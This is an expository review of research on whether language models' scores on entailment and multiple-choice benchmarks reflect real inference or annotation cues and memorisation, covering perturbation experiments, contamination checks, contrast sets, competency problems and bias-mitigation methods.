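Large language models can still get much of their score on older entailment datasets from cues, but they can also draw the right inference when the best-known cues are missing. The main evidence for both claims comes from an experiment that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis published in November 2026. They damaged sentence pairs so that a reader would struggle to label them, then measured how much each model's accuracy fell.

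### Deleting the nouns

The experiment covered eight large language models. Four have downloadable weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, ran on a cloud service. The experiment also included older models fine-tuned on the tasks, such as RoBERTa, for comparison.

Each model labelled ordinary sentence pairs, then the same pairs after a program had deleted every noun, deleted every verb or shuffled the words. Without its nouns, a premise like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" becomes "A is hunting for". In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the damaged pairs difficult or impossible to label. A model that still labels them correctly must rely on the words that remain, or on memory.

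The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, whose makers tried to keep out the cues that had helped earlier models. If models simply cope well with damaged text, they should keep about the same share of their accuracy on both datasets. If they rely on those cues, they should keep more of it on MNLI.

### How much of the score survives

Models start from different scores, and guessing alone gives 33.3% with three labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

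R = 100 × (perturbed accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

"Perturbed" means damaged and "clean" means undamaged. R is 100 if the damage does not lower the model's accuracy and 0 if it lowers it to the level of guessing.

GPT-4o, for example, scores 81.5% on MNLI and loses 20.9 points without nouns, which leaves 60.6%. So R is (60.6 − 33.3) / (81.5 − 33.3), or about 57%. The published figure is 56%.

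The loss of 20.9 points already includes a correction, because damaged text pushes models towards a single answer. GPT-4o's most frequent label covered 38% of the ordinary MNLI items and 65% of those without nouns, and its raw accuracy fell by 28.2 points. To remove this bias, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over all items before picking the label with the highest score. The correction doesn't use the right answers. It can make a large difference, raising what DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

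| Model | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy | MNLI retained without nouns | ANLI retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 56.1 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
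| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |

The models that answer directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models learned from the same data, and the larger scored ten points higher on undamaged ANLI, but they retained almost the same share on MNLI.

Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception. It did better on ANLI than on MNLI and retained similar shares of both. Reasoning may make a model less dependent on cues, but one model tested on 400 items per task is weak evidence. Grok also returns no scores for its answers, so the researchers couldn't correct for its bias. Since the correction more than doubled DeepSeek's figure on MNLI, Grok might look less exceptional if its figures were corrected too.

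The gap between the datasets does not prove that cues are responsible. ANLI is harder, and two of its three parts use passages from Wikipedia, where losing the names and other nouns may matter more than in a telephone conversation.

### Are cues responsible?

A better test compares items within MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to split the items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If cues in the hypothesis keep a model's accuracy up, the damage should lower accuracy less on easy items than on hard ones.

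When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones. When the words were put in random order, it lost 10.2 fewer. But when only nouns and verbs were kept, it lost slightly more on easy items. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes words like "not", "no" and "never", which are the strongest cues in MNLI hypotheses. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern.

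The other models did not. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on easy items without nouns, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. These models may use cues that a simple classifier misses, such as word overlap between the sentences. They may also have memorised parts of MNLI, which nobody outside the companies can check.

### New items that no model has seen

To rule out memorization, the researchers built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most items, two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the labels agreed. This left 168 items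 in MNLI's style and 148 in the other. The remaining 52 items pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.

These are the ranges across the models, in percent. Grok did not take the test in the last row.

| | MNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undamaged items | 98–100 | 93–98 |
| Retained without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Retained with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

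All eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items when nouns were removed, but when only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the items without cues.

The reversal is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. If "not" is deleted from "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish", the pair is no longer a contradiction but is still scored as one, so even a model that understood negation perfectly would lose points. When the nouns are removed instead, "A is hunting for" and "A is not hunting for" still conflict, and a reader could reasonably call them a contradiction.

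Removing the whole premise avoids this problem because it makes a legitimate comparison impossible. In this condition, six of the models retained between 17% and 39% on MNLI. The best of them, OLMo 3 32B, reached about 55% accuracy, and GPT-4o reached about 46%.

Some of this performance may come from knowledge. GPT-4o retained more without the premise on ANLI (37%) than on MNLI (26%), and a model may know whether a hypothesis about a Wikipedia subject is true. The same thing happens on BioASQ, whose biomedical questions come with passages of evidence. Without the evidence, models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions, although a classifier trained on the questions alone could not beat always giving the most common answer.

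The models' accuracy on the undamaged cue-free items is good evidence that they can also draw inferences. The language models scored 93% to 98% on these items, while the hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.9%, so the models must have compared the two sentences in some way. The items were fairly easy, though, and most had been labelled by a single volunteer. The instructions ruled out cues in the hypothesis but not word overlap, so the result doesn't show how the models compared the sentences.

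Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding a sentence pair is sufficient but not necessary for a high score on MNLI. A model that picks up on how the annotators wrote scores about as high as one that works out the answer.

### Memorised test items

A model can also do well because the test items were in its training data, a problem called contamination. MNLI has been public since 2017, and the web text that models are trained on may include copies of it. A model that has memorised an item might still answer it correctly when its nouns are removed.

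OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search a closely related collection for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises and over 70% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI. Models were much less robust to damage on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memory made them robust. Long hypotheses from either dataset were rare in the collection, so it seems to contain the source texts but few of the test items.

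They also compared items whose premises appeared in the collection with items whose premises didn't. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected to by chance. RoBERTa is further evidence against memorization, because it learned from MNLI's training items, not its test items, and retained 72% without nouns. But the search can't find paraphrases, and its results don't cover models whose training data are secret.

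Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, argue that contamination is widespread on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in three ways:

- A web search found much of the question's wording, along with the right answer, for 13.8% of 513 questions.
- The models had to fill in a missing word of the question or the text of a missing wrong option. By this test, 72.5% of questions counted as memorised.
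- Accuracy fell by seven points on average when the questions referred to people and things indirectly instead of naming them.

The figure of 72.5% is probably much too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the question without having memorized it. In a similar test by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of the missing words in sentence pairs, but most of these also appeared in the other sentence. When the researchers excluded such words, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and MNLI did not stand out.

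Reproducing a wrong option word for word is more suspicious, and the six models did this 14% of the time on average. Reddy and Karmakar estimated how much contamination raised the scores, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. Their rewording test also has a problem, because DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing. A fault in reading the model's answers seems more likely than such a low ability.

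*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models and people tend to struggle with the same problems. On 160 problems about finding the best explanation, people were right 84.6% of the time where at least three quarters of the models were right, and 48.7% of the time where at least three quarters were wrong. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation of those problems, since models that had memorised them should do well on the hard ones too. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the same wording could mislead both people and models.

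### Answering without seeing the question

The multiple-choice counterpart of the hypothesis-only test is to show a model only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test on which GPT-4 had scored 95.3%. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version, it reached 93%. As the paper points out, these results don't show that a language model uses cues in the options when it also sees the question.

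In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions. All of them did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations to see how the models had chosen their answers. Some answers were based on a crude cue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options were a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, which all belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

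More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. On ARC, the question they guessed matched the real one 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, since students with partial knowledge do the same. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer, and the researchers could not rule out that some models remembered the questions.

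The strongest models can be the best at using shortcuts. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight different orders. Haiku chose the right answer in all eight orders for 1,419 questions, where chance would produce fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had got right in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining 8,128, again given only the options, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

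Simple rules such as choosing the longest option scored no higher than 30.1%, so GPT-5.6 was probably recognising real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". The Ukrainian civil code uses the word "minor", so someone who knows the code can pick the right option without the question. This knowledge is part of what the exam should test, but the score still can't show whether a model understood the question.

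The effect depends on the format. On LEXam, another set of law questions, the options only give the numbers of statements in the question, as in "i and iii". Models that saw these options without the question did no better than chance.

A dataset that has no shortcuts for one model may therefore have some for a stronger one. A model that knows more can also infer more from incomplete input.

### Correct definitions, failed applications

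Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question whether tests designed for people are valid for language models. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but they argue that this works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few good questions reveal the error.

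"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts examples and definitions into valid and invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f\* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on all of S but disagrees with it on some other question. The name refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

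For their main experiment, they took a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, with these error rates:

| Task | Published rate | Share of wrong answers |
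|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit a text so that it becomes or stops being an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues calculated the first published rate by doubling the share of wrong answers, so that guessing between "yes" and "no" would give a rate of 1.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

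*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. This objection is serious because the study's argument depends on a contrast with people, but it didn't test any, so it can't show that the gap between defining and applying is unique to models. The post also argues that the doubled rates exaggerate the failures, but it halves all three rates when only the first had been doubled.

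Applying a concept can also take skills that defining it doesn't. To complete a rhyme, a model has to know how words sound and find one that both rhymes and fits the sense of the line. GPT-4o may have understood the concept but failed to apply it, as its correct judgement of the result suggests.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested more directly for inconsistency by having models write an example of a concept and then judge, in a separate query, whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. The figure was about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so this kind of inconsistency was already rare in some models by early 2025.

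But in another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Some of these errors may come from difficult questions rather than a misunderstood concept.

### When the cue and the right answer part

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The short distance is a cue for walking, much as "not" is a cue for contradiction in SICK.

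Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model can also get such a question right with the heuristic of always choosing the more cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 scenarios, each in two versions with different right answers. In one scenario, the user has to move a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the right answer, because a lamp is light enough to carry.

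The table shows how often models chose the action the obstacle requires. An ideal model would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second.

| | Obstacle present | Obstacle removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on a test with only the first version, but it also chose the cautious action in 18% of cases where nothing required it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people. The figures for people are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

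They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with downloadable weights. The right answer is always to drive, so distance should not matter. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along nearly the same curve as in a question about going to a coffee shop. Needing the car only shifted the curve towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It was right because its preference for walking was weak even at short distances.

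These scenarios test practical common sense more than grammar. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises several studies of negation itself. Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 and similar models often ignored negation, and that larger models did no better, or did worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. Elkins and Chun found in 2026 that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation. That figure alone doesn't show that negation caused the errors, since a model that tends to endorse any action would also score badly.

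### Rules that go against familiar text

The best case for the models comes from tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, whose title uses a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, tests the idea that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. The study gave GPT-4o, Qwen3 (with and without reasoning), OLMo 2 and Llama 3 descriptions of invented languages but no examples of correct output.

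One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". One prompt listed these pairs but called for an ordinary English story. Another called for a story in a language built from them. If models only echoed the prompt, the two stories would contain similar numbers of rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the pairs made up 0.2% of the typical English story and 57% of the typical story in the invented language. Llama 3 without instruction training showed no reliable difference.

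Translating between two invented languages is harder than using letters from a list on request. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, "-jx" changes from present to past, and "-kz" changes from future to present, so a model that copies an ending gets the tense wrong. The full task combined about 15 such rules, and Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced exactly the right translation.

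A harder version used mostly numbers and punctuation, so that a correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer, the typical score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 pieces of text from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so memory is unlikely to explain the exact translations. Patterns in which words usually occur together are also hard to use as an explanation, because the right answers resemble nothing in ordinary text. The study is good evidence that at least one model could represent and apply new grammar rules from a description. It doesn't show that models usually work this way, and the researchers present it only as proof that such abstraction exists. They found performance fell as the output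 looked less like English, so familiar patterns still had a strong influence.

### The dispute over current models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write. Some sceptics have an argument that doesn't depend on test results. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book and produces fluent Chinese answers without understanding them. Bender and Alexander Koller later imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk but can't help when the other asks how to fend off a bear, because it has never connected words with things.

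If this argument is right, even a perfect score on cue-free items would not show that a model understands language. But the argument matters less for narrower claims, because researchers can test whether a model treats "not" as reversing a statement, or can tell the subject from the object, without settling whether it understands what a bear is.

Other sceptics rely on experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which good performance proved fragile or failed to carry over to related tasks. On this view, success on a particular task is weak evidence of human-like thinking. The car wash results fit this view well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, since they generalise systematically and reason in several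 steps, but that this does not amount to human-like understanding.

Part of the disagreement is about which models the evidence covers. In 2022 Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, warned researchers against using the failures of older systems as evidence about the best current ones. Later results on HANS support his warning. BERT got 16% of the misleading word-overlap items right in 2019, but GPT-4 got all of them right by 2024, so BERT's score did not reflect a limit of language models in general.

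The warning applies to much of the newer evidence too. The experiments on potemkin understanding used models from 2024 and early 2025. The study that found a working negation mechanism even when models answered wrongly tested models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The invented-language experiments tested models of the same generation as GPT-4o, so both their failures and their successes may understate what newer models can do.

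The evidence on stronger models is more limited. It includes the car wash scenarios, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Ukrainian law questions, which covered GPT-5.6. Published tests of this kind on the leading models of December 2026 are hard to find. Shortcuts do not necessarily disappear as models improve. GPT-5.6 could answer half of the law questions without reading them, which most weaker models could not do.

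## What makes a test score good evidence of a linguistic property?

A score of 50% on the filtered Ukrainian law questions would be no evidence that GPT-5.6 had understood them, because it can get that score from the answer options alone. In general, a score supports the claim that a model has a property only as far as a model with the property is likelier to get that score than a model that uses a heuristic. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

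LR = P(score | the model has the property) / P(score | the model uses the heuristic)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. Suppose the property is a grasp of negation and the heuristic is "if the hypothesis contains *not*, answer contradiction". At first, it seems equally likely that a model has the property or uses the heuristic. A model passes a test if it scores at least 80%. The heuristic does well on the first test and badly on the second.

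| | Test the heuristic passes | Test the heuristic fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the property | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of passing with the heuristic | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 45 |
| Probability of the property after a pass | 51% | 98% |
| Probability of the property after a fail | 33% | 9% |

More test items do not help show whether a model has learned the property or uses a heuristic if both explanations predict the same answers. If a model with the property gets an item right 95% of the time and the heuristic gets it right 5% of the time, one right answer multiplies the odds in favor of the property over the heuristic by 19, and three multiply them by almost 7,000. A thousand items that both get right 95% of the time do not change the odds. This assumes the items are independent, which sentences from a single template usually are not.

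The ratio also depends on which heuristic is the rival. If a model using a second heuristic would pass the harder test 90% of the time, the ratio for that heuristic is 1, so passing isn't evidence against it. For example, when BERT was trained on HANS-like items, it seems to have replaced the overlap rule with a rule about passive premises.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Linguists have long compared minimal pairs, which differ in a single feature. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to ten existing datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew a dataset well, often its makers, took items from the test set and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. For example, they turned "They demanded talks with local US commanders" into "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase belongs to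 "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second.

An original test item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for the set only if it answers every item correctly. Gardner and colleagues call the share of sets that a model gets credit for "consistency". Suppose there are two possible labels and each set is a pair of items with different right answers. A rule that ignores the difference between the items gives both the same answer, so it gets 50% of the items right but 0% of the pairs. Random guessing also gets 50% of the items right, but 25% of the pairs.

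The pair has to keep the cue fixed, though. If its two hypotheses differ only in the word "not", a rule that answers "contradiction" when it finds "not" and "entailment" otherwise can get both right. A better pair keeps the hypothesis with "not" and changes the premise, as in the sleeping turtle example. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes the general point that a predictor relying only on a spurious cue can't label both the original and the altered item correctly.

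The next table covers four datasets with one edited version per original. The models date from 2020 or earlier, and the figures are percentages.

| Task | Model, originals | Model, edited | Model, both right | People, originals / edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 / 90.3 |
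| Applying a described effect to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 / 73.0 |
| What does a phrase like "with great urgency" belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested |

People did nearly as well on the edited items, so the edits did not simply make the task harder. The last row is the most striking because a parser of the same design had found 95.7% of the grammatical links in a standard test. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser in that row relied on the words "demanded talks with" and almost never used what followed.

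On film reviews, BERT failed 22.2% of the pairs, almost exactly the sum of its error rates on the two versions (6.2% and 15.8%). If those rates hold for the same reviews, BERT hardly ever got both versions wrong, and in nearly every failed pair it gave the two reviews the same label.

Writing the edits took one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. A contrast set's main weakness is that it covers only the changes its writers thought of. Gardner and colleagues say it has only negative predictive power, meaning it can reveal a wrong rule but can't confirm a right one. This is slightly too strong, since a pass is evidence against every rule that would have failed. But a pass is no evidence against a rule that labels the edited item correctly for the wrong reason. In one film review, the editor changed "promising" to "perfect" and "copious" to "hilarious",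 so a program that counts enthusiastic words might well label both versions correctly.

### Items written to fool a model

Adversarial collection uses a model to find items that its heuristics get wrong. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses and a trained model labeled them. The test set consists of items that the model got wrong and whose intended labels other people confirmed. A model that relies on the same heuristics should fail on these items too, so a high score is strong evidence against those heuristics. ANLI was also harder than MNLI for nearly all the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested.

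ANLI's writers still left cues in the hypotheses, so a model has to do clearly better than the hypothesis-only score of 48.2% before its result is much evidence of inference. On the third part of ANLI, Saxon and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 49.8% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 48.1% with the hypothesis alone.

The full model and the hypothesis-only model were often right on different items. Both were right on only about 27% of the test set, close to the 24% expected of two unrelated classifiers with these scores. The hypothesis-only model alone was right on about another 21%. So the full model seems to have worked differently rather than using the same cues, though it was not much more accurate.

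Gardner and colleagues kept models out of their procedure because involving a model biases the data towards that model's particular failures. A recent example is Ovcharov's law questions, which were filtered against Claude Haiku 4.5 but still contained shortcuts that GPT-5.6 could use.

### Items written by experts

Dataset makers can also change who writes the items. For *IndoNLI*, an Indonesian NLI dataset, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) used 27 computer science students and five of the paper's own authors. These five each had at least seven years' experience in language processing. They had to spread their items over phenomena such as idioms, comparisons and reasoning about time, and tag each item by phenomenon. Only the students' items went into the training set.

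| | Students' items | Experts' items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.1 | 89.1 |
| XLM-R, the best model | 82.3 | 70.3 |
| XLM-R, hypothesis only | 59.8 | 46.0 |
| Most common label | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The expert items were easier for people and harder for the model, as we would expect from a good test of the intended ability if the model relies on cues. The negation cue was weaker in the expert items but still present. Contradictions made up 80% of the students' hypotheses containing "tidak" ("not") and 62% of the experts'.

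Word overlap may explain some of XLM-R's errors. In the students' items, entailed hypotheses shared 31.8% of their words with the premise and neutral ones 21.1%. The experts used more of their own wording, so their entailed hypotheses shared only 21.1%, the same as the students' neutral ones. On the experts' items, XLM-R got 90.1% of the neutral pairs right but only 56.6% of the entailed ones. This could happen if the model had learned to treat low overlap as a sign of "neutral", or if it answers "neutral" whenever it can't follow an inference. The accuracies alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

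Mahendra and colleagues point out that the hypothesis-only classifier never trained on the expert items, so it may have missed cues peculiar to those five writers. The accuracy achievable from the hypothesis alone could therefore be higher than 46%.

### New items

The standard remedy for contamination is to write new test items, since a model can't have memorised a sentence that didn't exist when it was trained. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that models did significantly worse on new questions written in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and that contamination is the likely reason.

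Using new test items makes a high score stronger evidence only against the possibility that the model memorised the answers. People who write new items from the old instructions will probably leave the same cues in them, which is why Gardner and colleagues reject collecting more data as a way to remove annotation artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also forbade the best-known cues in part of their set of 368 new items, so that part addresses both memorisation and cues.

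### Can a dataset be free of cues?

If dataset makers could remove every cue, no heuristic would pass the test and plain accuracy would be good evidence. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set out what this would require. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, the condition is

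p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

They argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can appear in a negative or sarcastic one, and a competent reader doesn't decide from that word alone. They consider any correlation between a single word and a label spurious in a test of understanding. They accept that relying on "amazing" is sensible if the aim is just to sort reviews accurately.

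They then show why people can hardly produce such a dataset. Suppose a writer thinks of items in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels, but discards a negative item containing the word with probability r. For every positive item with "amazing", 1 − r negative ones remain, so

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.1, the probability is 0.526 instead of 0.5. To decide whether such a deviation could be chance, Gardner and colleagues calculate

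z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias and n the number of times the word occurs. If "amazing" occurs 100 times, z is about 0.5 and nobody would notice the bias. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is about 5.3. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore doesn't dilute a cue. It gives a model more evidence from which to learn it.

In SNLI, this test finds many more cues than a ranking by PMI. The strongest cues for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are only slightly more common in neutral examples but occur very often overall. To see whether a model learns such cues, the researchers gave a fine-tuned ALBERT single words in place of whole sentences. A label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the strongest statistical link to it than for those with the weakest. One-word inputs are very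 unnatural, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

Editing test items can make individual words less predictive of the answer, depending on how the editing is done. According to the theory, edits should change the label about half the time, whichever words the editor changes. The contrast sets for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, came close to this, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had much the same cues as the originals, presumably because editors made reviews positive by adding positive words.

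*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, one of several replies published in 2022, argues that balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations, while balancing it too much discards meaningful signal. For instance, even if each word is equally common under every label, a pair of words such as "not" and "sleeping" can still predict the label. One could then balance pairs, then triples, but if every combination of words were equally common under every label, a model would have nothing left to learn from.

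The other objection is that some correlations are legitimate. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* separates features that have no bearing on the label from features on which the label really depends. In SNLI, "cat" has no bearing on the label and correlates with contradiction only because of the photos the dataset happens to use. The label does depend on "not", since removing it from a hypothesis often changes the right answer, so a model that ignored it would make mistakes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that a word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would not change the label, and can fail to correlate even if changing it would. Since nearly every word correlates with some label, he concludes that researchers need knowledge of the subject to identify the harmful correlations.

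These replies are convincing about training data but matter less for tests. A test that contains some cues can still give a high likelihood ratio if it has enough items on which the suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer, and a separate score for those items.

### Can a model be cured of its cues?

Researchers have also tried changing the training rather than the data, so that a model gains less from a known cue. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested three such methods.

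- **Reweighting** gives less weight to training items whose answer the cue predicts.
- **Product of experts** combines the model's predictions during training with those of a classifier that uses only the cue, so the model has little reason to learn the cue itself.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains the model to be less certain on items that the cue predicts.

They built six datasets with two cues each and applied the methods to only one cue. In a pronoun task, a model had to judge whether "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders" implies that the sniper had the orders. The known cue was a particular opening word, and the hidden cue was whether both sentences began with the same phrase.

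This table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with the hidden cue on the three English datasets. A model that ignores the cue scores about 0.5.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| "And" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Pronouns | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

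Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six datasets. Confidence regularisation increased it in three and reduced it in the other three. In the pronoun task, reweighting led BERT to replace one heuristic with another. Agreement with the known cue fell from 0.924 to 0.474, but accuracy on items without either cue was no better than guessing, at 50.2% before and 51.1% after.

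Removing the hidden cue from the data didn't help either. With no shortcut left, BERT still scored close to 50% on the pronoun task, so the task was apparently too hard for it to learn from those examples. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that these methods can be useful when a model can learn the task but has found a shortcut.

The datasets are artificial, with strong cues that the researchers planted. They tried only one other model, DeBERTa-large, and got similar results. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with real data. It is still a reason for caution when a debiased model does better on a challenge set such as HANS, because the improvement is evidence only against the model's use of the heuristics that HANS targets.

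### Construct validity

The same concern applies to every benchmark named after an ability. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. In their study, 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
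| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
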